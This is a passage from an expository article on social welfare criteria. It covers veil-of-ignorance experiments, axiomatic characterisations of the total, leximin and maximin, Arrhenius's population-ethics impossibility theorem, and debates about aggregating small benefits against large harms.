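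Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take their findings to support theories that judge actions by their consequences. But the findings do not favour the total over leximin. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the two patients live to 80 and 25, and if the younger one gets it, they live to 65 and 80. Giving it to the younger patient therefore produces a higher total and a better worst-off life. On the footbridge, if the six lives are otherwise alike, leximin also favours pushing, because fewer people end up in the worst position.

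In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) made the two aims conflict. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game in which four players harvest trees for a cash bonus, some from much poorer fields than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which favoured the players with good fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

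| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, veil compared with no veil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference |

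Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, although the other principle offered a larger expected harvest. In study 2, the researchers moved some people who had benefited from this choice to a good field, where it no longer helped them. Among the people moved, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil would have made the same choice again, compared with 30% of the others.

In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons. The result of study 5 also suggests that describing some players as "most disadvantaged" partly explains the choices.

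The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues asked participants whether to save more lives or more years of life when doing so meant pushing someone or passing over the patient who came first. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants whether to help the worst-off or produce more overall. In both, the veil moved people away from self-interest or a rule about how to act, and towards whichever impartial aim the experiment offered.

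In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) offered both aims in the same choice. They told 239 Italian participants that a self-driving car was about to crash and that they were equally likely to be its passenger or any one of three pedestrians. Participants chose between three sets of survival chances.

| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
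|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most survivors | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | **74.5%** |
| Best worst chance | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |

When the options showed only the percentages, not whose they were, 64% of participants chose the most survivors and 33% chose the best chance for the worst-off. When the options also showed who had which chance, the figures were 52% and 42%. The researchers had expected the opposite shift, since they took the first version to represent Rawls's thicker veil and the second to represent Harsanyi's. But participants had an equal chance of being each person in both versions, so neither tested how people choose without probabilities. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, which may explain some of the change.

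Critics have also objected to the earlier car experiment. According to Bruno and colleagues, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) argued in *Moral Decision Making* that a 9-in-10 chance of being a pedestrian simply makes it selfish to save the pedestrians. That is true, but Harsanyi's argument works the same way. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone sides with the larger group when everyone has the same amount at stake.

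## Which assumptions lead to which criterion

Cases such as the utility monster test a criterion against people's judgements about particular societies. Social choice theorists also start from axioms and prove which criteria meet them all. The total, leximin and leximax share most of their axioms. They differ mainly in what they let us compare between people.

### Two ways to relabel the same lives

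Suppose three people have levels (1, 2, 8) in society P and (4, 4, 4) in society Q. Q has the higher total, 12 against 11. Q also ranks higher under leximin, while P ranks higher under leximax.

How we may change the numbers that represent people's well-being depends on what we can compare between people. If we can compare only levels, we may stretch the scale, so a person at 8 could just as well be at 80. If we can compare only gains and losses, we may add a constant to one person's numbers in both societies.

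| Relabelling | P | Q | Total favours | Leximin favours | Leximax favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 8) | (4, 4, 4) | Q | Q | P |
| Change 8 to 80 | (1, 2, 80) | (4, 4, 4) | **P** | Q | P |
| Add 10 to the first two people's levels | (11, 12, 8) | (14, 14, 4) | Q | **P** | **Q** |

Stretching the scale can reverse the total's ranking, and adding constants can reverse the rankings of leximin and leximax. An invariance axiom requires that a certain kind of relabelling not change the ranking. Allowing only comparisons of levels therefore excludes the total before any argument about fairness begins, and allowing only comparisons of gains excludes leximin and leximax.

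### Without any comparisons between people

In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) imagine a planner who needs a rule for ranking options, whatever pattern of welfare those options produce. They assume anonymity, strong Pareto and independence (the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two).

Strong Pareto and independence lead to welfarism. Suppose a town ranks a park that gives two residents welfare levels of 3 and 5 above a library that gives them 4 and 4. Later it must choose between a school at (3, 5) and a clinic at (4, 4). Suppose first that all four are available. By independence, the park is still better than the library. By strong Pareto, the park and the school are equally good, since each resident has the same welfare in both, and so are the library and the clinic. The school is therefore better than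 the clinic, and by independence this holds when only those two are available.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that two options are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend this assumption with Robert Goodin's principle that one option is better than another only if it is better for somebody. They warn that without this principle, society could make empty gestures that benefit nobody.

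If we cannot compare people at all, the conditions contradict each other. Anonymity makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good. Doubling the first person's numbers doesn't change the facts they describe, so (2, 0) and (0, 1) should be equally good too. But strong Pareto makes (2, 0) better than (1, 0), and so better than (0, 1). The contradiction remains even if we know the relative size of each person's own gains, because doubling someone's numbers preserves that information. If we drop anonymity, a version of Arrow's theorem shows that the only rules left are those under which one named person decides.

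### Comparing gains leads to the total

D'Aspremont and Gevers then let the planner compare gains and losses between people, but not levels of well-being. The only rule that satisfies all their conditions is now the total, or equivalently the average, since the population is fixed. Their proof, adapted from one that John Milnor published in 1954 about decisions under uncertainty, starts with two societies that have the same total, such as (2, 7) and (4, 5).

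| Step | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 7) | (4, 5) |
| Subtract 2 from the first person's levels and 5 from the second person's | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Put each list in rising order | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The subtraction doesn't change how the two societies compare, because each person's gain or loss between them is the same as before. Anonymity permits the reordering. The lists are now identical, so the original societies are equally good. Longer lists may need several rounds of subtracting and reordering, but the lists for any two societies with equal totals end up identical. If one society has a higher total, it is better by strong Pareto. For example, (2, 8) is better than (4, 5), because it is better than (2, 7), which is as good as (4, 5).

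The proof does not assume separability, because separability follows from the invariance axiom. If a person's welfare is the same in both options, we can add any constant to it in both without changing the ranking.

Anyone who gives priority to the worse off will object to the subtraction. In the original societies, the first person is worse off than the second whichever option we choose, but this is no longer true after the subtraction. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the total's insensitivity to distribution is built into the invariance axiom. The proof is therefore a good reason to add up welfare if we cannot compare levels, but it gives no reason to ignore levels to someone who thinks we can compare them.

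### Two-person conflicts lead to leximin

Hammond equity applies only when two people's interests conflict and everyone else is unaffected. But combined with anonymity and strong Pareto, it lets one person's interests outweigh those of any number of others. In this example, each society is better than the one above it.

| Society | Why it is better than the one above |
|---|---|
| (2, 50, 90) | |
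| (2.3, 50, 3.5) | Hammond equity, with the first person gaining and the third losing |
| (2.6, 3.5, 3.5) | Hammond equity, with the first person gaining and the second losing |
| (3, 4, 4) | Strong Pareto |

By transitivity, (3, 4, 4) is better than (2, 50, 90). If the lowest levels tie, we can keep that person's level fixed and apply the same steps to the next worst-off. The result is leximin. If we reverse Hammond equity, so that it favors the better-off person in every such conflict, we get leximax.

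Hammond equity is a strong assumption, but d'Aspremont and Gevers show that we can almost do without it when only levels are comparable. Suppose Ann is worse off than Ben in both options and their interests conflict. Their four levels must then come in a fixed order, with Ann's two below Ben's two. Stretching the scale can turn any such conflict into any other, and separability lets us ignore everyone else. So the ranking must always favour the worse-off person, always favour the better-off person, or always treat the two options as equally good.

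When one distribution is better for the worse-off person and another is better for the better-off person, the two cannot always be equally good. If (3, 4) were as good as (1, 10), then (2, 4) would be too, because the conflict is of the same kind. That would make (3, 4) and (2, 4) equally good, which violates strong Pareto, so only leximin and leximax remain.

To exclude leximax, d'Aspremont and Gevers add a "minimal equity" axiom, which requires that the rule is not leximax. Blackorby and Bossert use a version that requires the rule not to favour the better-off person in at least one conflict with a worse-off person. One case is enough because, under the invariance axiom, only the order of levels matters. Most people would agree that (49, 50) is better than (1, 51). Moving from the second to the first, Ann gains 48 points and Ben loses one. Under the axiom, (1.001, 1.002) must then be better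 than (1, 1,000,000). This seems to reveal a drawback of the invariance axiom more than it supports leximin, because our first judgement depended on how much Ann stood to gain.

D'Aspremont and Gevers summarise their results for the total and leximin in a table. The version below adds leximax. "Needed" means they use the axiom to derive the criterion, and "met" means the criterion satisfies the axiom but they don't use it to derive the criterion. Their derivation of leximax also uses the reversed version of Hammond equity, which is not in the table.

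| Axiom | Total | Leximin | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Strong Pareto | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Anonymity | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Separability | Met | Needed | Met |
| Minimal equity | Met | Needed | Violated |
| Only gains and losses are comparable | Needed | Violated | Violated |
| Only levels are comparable | Violated | Needed | Met |

One might choose leximin because a planner needs less information to compare people's levels of well-being than to compare their gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that this is so once we allow comparisons between people at all. They think it more natural to compare both levels and gains, and ask which rules would then remain.

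### Comparing both levels and gains

In 1978, Deschamps and Gevers worked out which assumptions lead to which criterion when levels, gains and losses are all comparable between people. In this case, we can still move the zero and change the unit of the well-being scale, as long as we do the same for everyone. D'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 survey gives a version of the theorem for three or more people, which assumes strong Pareto, separability and a symmetry condition. The symmetry condition requires that for any two people, there is at least one pair of equally good options where switching from one to the other makes one person better off and the other worse off, and affects nobody else.

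The only rules left are leximin, leximax and rules that rank a society higher if it has a higher weighted sum of welfare, with a positive weight for each person. With full anonymity, the weights are equal and the sum is the ordinary total. The theorem does not determine how to rank societies with equal sums, so a rule could compare totals first and break ties by leximin.

Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, gives an elementary proof for the anonymous case, based on a threshold that can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. We can picture the threshold by comparing two people at levels 0 and 1 with two people at the same level. Under the total, the two situations are equally good when the shared level is 0.5. Under leximin, any shared level above 0 is better than 0 and 1, and under leximax, any shared level below 1 is worse.

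A threshold of 0.25 looks like a reasonable compromise, but it leads to a contradiction when there are three people. Under this threshold, one point for the worse-off of two people makes up for a loss of three points for the better-off one. If three people are at 10, 20 and 30, giving the first person a point makes up for taking three from the second, so (11, 17, 30) is as good as (10, 20, 30). Giving the second person those three points back makes up for taking nine from the third, so (11, 20, 21) is also as good. But applying the rule directly to the first and third people makes (11, 20, 27) as good as (10, 20, 30). So (11, 20, 27) and (11, 20, 21) would be equally good, even though the third person has six more points in the former and the other two have the same in both.

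We can also trade directly between the first and third people. The second person is unaffected, so by separability the usual rate applies, and (11, 20, 27) is as good as (10, 20, 30). That makes (11, 20, 27) and (11, 20, 21) equally good, although the third person is six points worse off in (11, 20, 21). Every other finite rate of exchange has the same problem, except the total's rate of one for one. Leximin and leximax avoid it because they have no finite rate.

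The argument assumes that the rate is the same at every level, which follows from treating the zero as arbitrary. If the rate can vary, we can give the worse off some extra weight without giving them absolute priority, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. Then (1, 9) and (4, 4) are equally good, each scoring 4. If we add 5 to every level, they become (6, 14) and (9, 9), which score 6.19 and 6, so the first is now better. The invariance axiom rules out this change in ranking. But if zero is the neutral level, moving it changes which lives are worth living, and there is no obvious reason why the ranking should not change too.

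Blackorby and Bossert consider the case where zero welfare has a fixed meaning and only the unit is arbitrary. Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity then allow a family of rules that add up powers of welfare, such as square roots. These rules can also give extra weight to levels below zero. If we use square roots and keep the minus sign for negative levels, (−1, −9) scores −4 and (−5, −5) scores about −4.47, so the rule favours inequality below zero even though it favours equality above zero.

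If we treat the zero as arbitrary, continuity removes leximin and leximax from the Deschamps–Gevers list and requires societies with equal sums to be equally good. Adding anonymity leaves only the total. Assuming minimal equity instead of continuity removes only leximax, so we still have to choose between the total and leximin.

### One rank decides

Maximin and the plain maximum are missing from these theorems because they violate strong Pareto and separability. They are included in a result by Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts, which uses only weak Pareto instead of strong Pareto. Weak Pareto is the condition that a society is better if everyone is better off. If only levels are comparable, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity are those that compare societies by how well off the person at one chosen rank is, such as the worst off or the best off.

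That rank can be the lowest, which gives maximin, or the highest, which gives the maximum. It can also be the middle one, which makes (1, 5, 9) better than (4, 4, 100) because 5 is higher than 4. A version of Hammond equity weakened to allow ties would exclude every rank but the lowest. None of these rules satisfies strong Pareto, so anyone who compares only levels and treats people anonymously must give up either continuity, as leximin does, or strong Pareto, as maximin does.

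The table collects the results for a fixed population of at least three people. Every row also assumes anonymity.

| What we can compare between people | Other conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strong Pareto | No ranking |
| Gains and losses only | Strong Pareto | The total |
| Levels only | Strong Pareto, separability | Leximin and leximax |
| Levels only | Weak Pareto, continuity | Rules that use one rank, including maximin and the maximum |
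| Both | Strong Pareto, separability | Leximin, leximax, and the total with ties left open |
| Both | Strong Pareto, separability, continuity | The total |

### If one doubts an axiom

A theorem of this kind cannot make a criterion more credible than the axioms behind it, and some axioms are very close to the conclusion. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention a derivation of the total from strong Pareto and "incremental equity", which requires that it makes no difference which of two people receives a given gain. Somebody who wants to help the worse off first will reject incremental equity. In their survey, they say that the axiomatic approach can show which value judgements are compatible but cannot settle disputes between people who hold different ones.

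Separability is more open to doubt than it first appears. Sakamoto compares (10, 20, 90, 100) with (8, 30, 90, 100), where only the first two people are affected. Suppose we give a weight of 0.7 to whoever is worst off and 0.1 to each of the others. The first society is then better, by 28 to 27.6. If the two unaffected people are at 1 and 0 instead of 90 and 100, the second is better, by 3.9 to 3.1. This violates separability, since the ranking depends on people who are unaffected, but it is sensible because the person at 10 was the worst off in the first comparison and is better off than two others in the second. Weakening separability to allow such rankings makes it possible to use rank-weighted sums and various mixtures of these with leximin.

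In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) raise a deeper objection to the invariance axioms. They argue that the standard framework confuses a change in the scale with a change in people's lives. Their example is a rule that uses the total if everyone in both options reaches a decent minimum, set at 25 on the original scale, and maximin otherwise.

| Situation | First option | Second option | Minimum | Better option |
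|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare and unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | First |
| Everyone's welfare halves | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | Second |
| Welfare stays halved, and we also halve the unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | Second |

Nobody's welfare changes between the last two rows, so the ranking should stay the same, and it does. But the last row has the same numbers as the first and a different ranking. The standard framework requires the same numbers to produce the same ranking, so it excludes the rule. Morreau and Weymark think the rule should be allowed, since it can refer to a real level of welfare whether we write that level as 25 or 50. Similarly, the freezing point of water is significant whether we write it as 0 in Celsius or 32 in Fahrenheit.

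One proposal is to record the scale along with the numbers. The invariance axioms then only determine how to translate a ranking from one scale to another, and the proof that the total is the only possible rule no longer works. One can still defend invariance as a moral claim, for example that only gains and losses should matter, but this needs a moral argument from outside the theorems. That argument might start from risk, as Harsanyi tried to do, or from limits on adding up small benefits, as in some derivations of leximin.

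### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

When population size varies, it is hard to find any criterion that satisfies all the conditions people want. The mere addition argument can be turned into a proof that some attractive conditions conflict, but defenders of the total can avoid the problem by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) tries to rule out that response by using five weaker conditions, and proves that no ranking satisfies them all.

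| Condition | What it requires | Broken by |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two societies are the same size, a perfectly equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other | None of the four |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for leaving one person slightly worse off | Maximin and leximin |
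| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level | The maximum |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of bad lives, at some level, that is never better to add than any number of good lives | The average |
| Weak Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living | The total |

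Arrhenius points out the problem for the total, and the problems for the other criteria follow from the conditions. Under the total, a population with a billion people at −100 and just over two trillion at 0.1 is better than one with a billion people at 100. However many terrible lives there are, enough slightly good ones can outweigh them. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion can consistently reject the Very Repugnant one, for instance by giving suffering more weight, but a supporter of the plain total cannot.

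The average violates Weak Non-Sadism for the same reason that it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. For any number of bad lives, the existing population could be so large and happy that adding those lives would lower its average less than adding enough good but below-average lives. Critical-level utilitarianism with a level above zero also violates this condition, although it avoids the total's problem.

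The maximum ranks one person at 100 and a billion at 1 above a billion and one people at 99, and replacing the billion with a larger number would not change the ranking. Maximin and leximin fail in the opposite way. They rank one person at −49 and a billion at 1 above one person at −50 and a billion at 100.

That last ranking has defenders. Knutsson thinks a satisfactory theory should not let making happy people happier compensate for someone else's negative welfare. On this view, most of Arrhenius's theorems pose no threat, because they rest on a false assumption. This reply is serious when the worst-off person is in torment, but it supports leximin less than it might seem to. Knutsson's objection concerns gains to people who already have good lives, so one can accept it without accepting leximin's implication that a billion people should fall from 100 to −99 to spare one person a single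 point of suffering.

Arrhenius does not assume that we can rank every pair of societies, so we cannot escape his theorem just by declaring some of them incomparable. His proof does assume that a finite number of small steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Views such as Nebel's, on which trivial goods never add up to an important one, can deny this. Arrhenius answers that even if there were infinitely many levels between two lives, we could choose a series of levels as finely spaced as we liked and apply the proof to those. This answer works if all differences in welfare are of one kind, but views such as Nebel's dispute that they are.

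### Infinitely many generations

If the future has no end, totals can be infinite, and even the existence of a usable ranking depends on which welfare levels are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, look for a numerical score for endless sequences of generations. The score must stay the same if finitely many generations swap levels, and it must rise if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They can construct one if the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on. It resembles leximin, since the better sequence is the one with fewer generations at level 1 or, in a tie, fewer at level 2, and so on up to the first level with infinitely many generations. But no such score exists if the possible levels include a series that runs on forever both upwards and downwards, as the positive and negative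 whole numbers do. Every continuous scale includes such a series, even one limited to levels between 0 and 1. Rankings without a score still exist in that case, but nobody can describe one explicitly. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, find a similar limit for Hammond equity. They can describe a ranking that satisfies it along with strong Pareto if every set of possible levels has a lowest member, but not if levels can descend forever. The ranking they describe is not anonymous, because it puts (1, 0, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, 1, …), which favours the earlier generation. A planner with a continuous scale of welfare therefore has to give up one of these conditions or leave some futures unranked.

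## Small benefits to many against large losses to a few

Some of Arrhenius's conditions concern large gains that come with a slight loss to one person. Opinion divides more sharply when each gain is tiny and the one loss is severe. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would take the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

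Suppose waiting would lower Jones's lifetime welfare by 1 point, and missing fifteen minutes of football would lower each viewer's by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Under the total criterion, and therefore the average, we should rescue Jones if fewer than 100,000 people are watching and leave him there if more are. Under leximin and the maximum, the answer depends on how Jones's welfare ranks in society, not on the number of viewers. The table assumes that all five million other people are watching.

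| Jones's place, rescued or not | Total | Leximin | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | Wait | **Rescue** | Wait |
| In the middle | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Best-off | Wait | Wait | **Rescue** |

Under leximin, we should rescue Jones only if he has the worst life of all. If one viewer's life is worse, that viewer's fifteen minutes of football take priority over Jones's agony. Scanlon, however, would rescue Jones whether or not Jones was the worst-off person, as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne note in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*.

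Scanlon's case is about what we should do, while the criteria rank outcomes. A supporter of the total could therefore say that the outcome would be better if Jones waited, but that we should rescue him anyway. Consequentialists cannot say this, because they think it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome.

### From headaches to a death

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that consequentialists should accept that it can be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare a vast number of people another hour of a mild headache. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Continuing in this way, we reach a terrible injury that is worse than a death if enough people suffer it. So enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

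Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, sets out an argument of this kind in four premises, which he takes from Dale Dorsey.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| A headache is bad | None of these philosophers |
| Harms to different people add up | John Taurek, in every case; Scanlon and Alex Voorhoeve, when one person faces a far greater harm than anyone else |
| In a line of harms running from death to a mild headache, enough cases of each harm are worse than one case of the harm before it | Dorsey |
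| If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C (transitivity) | Larry Temkin |

Norcross accepts all four premises and the conclusion. The third premise has to specify a definite series of harms. John Broome pointed out that if we say only that each harm has *some* lesser harm that can outweigh it, the series might go on forever without reaching a harm as mild as a headache.

Taurek argued from what people may do for themselves, and *Innumerate ethics* (Parfit, 1978) reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose Y may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Taurek assumes that what we ought to do for strangers cannot depend on how much we in particular would lose. It follows that we, too, may save Y's arm rather than the stranger's life. That is very hard to accept, because Y's excuse is that the arm is his, and we would lose nothing by helping the stranger.

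Voorhoeve's view is more moderate. Claims to help can be added together, but a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The test is whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it first. Nobody may let a stranger die to get rid of their own headache, so no number of headaches counts against a death. Schönherr objects that this test, like Taurek's argument, relies on a permission that only the person affected has. If an official must choose between B's arm and C's life, even B can agree that the official should save C, although B might have been allowed to save his own arm. A third party therefore can't determine which claims to count from what people may do for themselves.

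Voorhoeve's view also conflicts with transitivity. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley that will cause one death on the left track, a million broken legs on the middle track or ten billion mild headaches on the right. Suppose broken legs count against a death and headaches count against broken legs, but headaches do not count against a death. Then the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Wherever the driver sends the trolley, another track would have been better. Norcross finds transitivity far more plausible than the claim that no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

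Dorsey (2009) avoids the cycle by claiming that a harm that interferes with the projects that shape someone's life is worse than any number of harms that do not. Schönherr replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but gets such bad headaches from the noise that he takes up the flute, his second choice. Dorsey's view implies that Bob's switch is worse than a million people having serious migraines for a month, as long as the migraines leave their projects intact. Moving the boundary between the two kinds of harm would only lead to a similar counterexample, and the same problem arises for Nebel's distinction between important and trivial goods.

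Norcross also argues that most of us already accept the conclusion without noticing, because we think it can be right to raise a speed limit even though this makes journeys only slightly more convenient for many people and kills a few. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the analogy dubious. The cases clearly differ, since the drivers who run the risk are mostly the people who save the time.

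In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) makes the point about risk more precisely. It is better for one person to die than for five million people to each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people to each run that risk than to each have a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Both premises are plausible, but for different reasons. The second is plausible because each person would accept a tiny risk of death to avoid their own headache. The person who dies in the first avoids no headache and gets nothing in return, and critics of the total have always objected to such uncompensated losses.

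### Two tyrannies

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden studied whether a criterion could avoid both what they call the "tyranny of aggregation" and the "tyranny of non-aggregation." In the first, tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. In the second, a tiny gain to the worst-off can justify a substantial sacrifice by any number of well-off people.

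*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber 2018) illustrates the total and leximin with a choice about the future. Everyone in every generation has the same welfare, and the present generation can make a sacrifice that would benefit all later generations equally. Under the total, it should make the sacrifice whenever there are enough later generations, even if each would gain almost nothing. It should never do so under leximin, even if the sacrifice is trivial and the benefits are enormous. Giving the worse off some finite extra weight gives the same answer as the total.

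In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that it is very hard to find anything in between. The version of their result below, from their paper with Vallentyne, uses especially weak conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Minimal non-aggregation | There are two welfare levels, one low and one high, such that if the worst-off are below the low one and the best-off are above the high one, any gain to one of the worst-off outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many of them there are |
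| Minimal aggregation | In every population above a certain size, large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person |
| Replication invariance | If we add the same number of exact copies of each person to both societies, the ranking stays the same |
| Acyclicity | If each society in a series is better than the one before, the first is not better than the last |

Minimal non-aggregation applies only if the best-off people remain the best-off and stay above the high level, and the person who gains stays below both the low level and the average. The total and the maximum violate minimal non-aggregation, and leximin violates minimal aggregation. No ranking satisfies all four conditions.

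### A hundred copies

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the proof with numbers. Suppose minimal non-aggregation applies when the poor are below 10 and the rich are above 80, and a gain of at least 2 points for one poor person outweighs a loss of 1 point for every rich person. Suppose also that minimal aggregation applies to groups of five or more, and gains of at least 50 points for everyone else outweigh a loss of less than 5 points for one person.

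Five people have welfare levels of (3, 100, 100, 100, 100) in X and (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) in Y. If we move from X to Y, one person loses 3 points and the other four gain 100 each, so Y is better by minimal aggregation. If we replace each person with a hundred people just like them, Y should still be better, by replication invariance.

Starting from the hundredfold version of Y, we help the poor people one at a time, and each time every rich person loses 1 point.

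| People helped so far | The 100 poor people | The 400 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all at 0 | 200 |
| 1 | one at 3, 99 at 0 | 199 |
| 2 | two at 3, 98 at 0 | 198 |
| 50 | 50 at 3, 50 at 0 | 150 |
| 100 | all at 3 | 100 |

Every step is an improvement by minimal non-aggregation, and the last row is the hundredfold version of X. By acyclicity, the hundredfold Y is not better than the hundredfold X, which contradicts the earlier result. Changing the numbers does not remove the contradiction, because we can always add more copies and take more steps. The proof assumes that welfare has no upper limit. If no life could go above 100, nobody could start above 80 and gain 50 points, and the conflict in this example would disappear.

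Theorists who want to keep both minimal conditions usually give up replication invariance. But then, if the 500 people lived on a hundred islands of five people, Y could be better than X on every island but worse for all the islands together.

Minimal non-aggregation seems more open to doubt. Over the whole series, each rich person loses 100 points so that each poor person can gain 3. Scanlon's judgement about one interrupted match gives us no reason to accept that. But if we rank societies only by people's welfare levels, the hundredth small loss must count the same as the first, as long as the rich are still above 80. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) makes a similar objection to Roger Crisp and Yitzhak Benbaji, who think that no number of chocolates for well-off people could outweigh relieving a badly-off person's pain. It argues that isolated examples are misleading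 because trivial losses necessarily add up to significant ones.

### Limits on sacrifice between generations

Zuber derives maximin in a similar way, from limits on what one generation should give up for others. He assumes anonymity, weak Pareto and consistency. Consistency requires that if one option is at least as good as another for each of two separate groups, it is at least as good for the two groups together, and if it is better for both, it is better for them together. Replication invariance follows from this condition.

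He combines these with either of two limits. One protects a poor present generation from unlimited sacrifices for a richer future. For any gain to the poor generation, there is some smaller loss, possibly minute, that all the later generations should accept, however many there are.

Suppose a gain of 1 point for one person justifies a loss of half a point for each of the others, and compare (5, 106) with (6, 6). In 200 copies of the first society, 200 people are at 5 and 200 are at 106. We raise one poor person to 6 and take half a point from every rich person, then do the same for the next poor person, and so on. After 200 steps, each rich person has lost 100 points and everybody is at 6. So (6, 6) is at least as good as (5, 106). If the acceptable loss were only a millionth of a point, we would need 100 million copies, but the conclusion would be the same.

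Under the other limit, a present generation that is richer than later ones should accept a loss up to some fixed size if enough poorer generations benefit, even if each benefits very little. Suppose the fixed size is 1 point and 1,000 generations are enough. One generation starts at 106 and 1,000 start at 5. In each step, the rich generation loses 1 point and each poor one gains a ten-thousandth of a point. After 100 steps, the rich generation is at 6 and the poor ones are at 5.01. The rich generation has lost 100 points, and the others have gained 10 in total. Zuber then brings down one rich generation after another in this way, and uses replication invariance to show that the society with the higher lowest level is always better. With continuity added, either limit leads to exactly maximin.

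The second limit sets a minimum for how many people must gain, but not for how much each must gain. It may still appeal to supporters of the total, because it lets many people's gains outweigh one person's loss. If each of the 1,000 poorer generations also had to gain at least a thousandth of a point, the total would satisfy the condition in this example, and maximin would no longer follow.

In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto derives leximin instead, by replacing weak Pareto with strong Pareto and using a version of non-aggregation that applies to everyone, rich or poor. Both derivations use a condition that allows only tiny losses at each step, but many steps together can justify losses of any size.

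### Letting the choice depend on the options

Fleurbaey and colleagues examine what happens if we give up each condition. Without acyclicity, we can use a rule, based on ideas of Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, that compares individual complaints instead of adding them up. Each person's complaint about an option is how much worse it is for them than the alternative. If we measure this as the difference between the square roots of their welfare in the two options, a given loss counts for more when the person is badly off. The better option is the one whose largest complaint is smaller, with ties broken by the next largest.

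| Options compared | Largest complaint about each | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 15) and (1, 0, 17) | 0.25 and 1 | (1, 1, 15) |
| (1, 0, 17) and (0, 0, 25) | 0.88 and 1 | (1, 0, 17) |
| (0, 0, 25) and (1, 1, 15) | 1 and 1.13 | (0, 0, 25) |

The rule meets both minimal conditions but ranks the options in a circle. We can stop this by comparing what each person gets with the best they could get in *any* available option. If all three options are available, the rule selects (1, 0, 17). The largest complaint against (1, 0, 17) is 1, the same as for (0, 0, 25), but the second largest is smaller. If we then remove (0, 0, 25), which the rule had rejected, it switches to (1, 1, 15). Two of the three authors think a theory of what is permissible must not do this, and the third disagrees. Either way, the rule now only picks a society from a given list instead of ranking them.

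### Drawing a poverty line

One could instead limit minimal aggregation to gains among people below a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that first minimises people's total shortfall from the line, giving extra weight to those furthest below it. People above the line count only if two societies tie on this measure.

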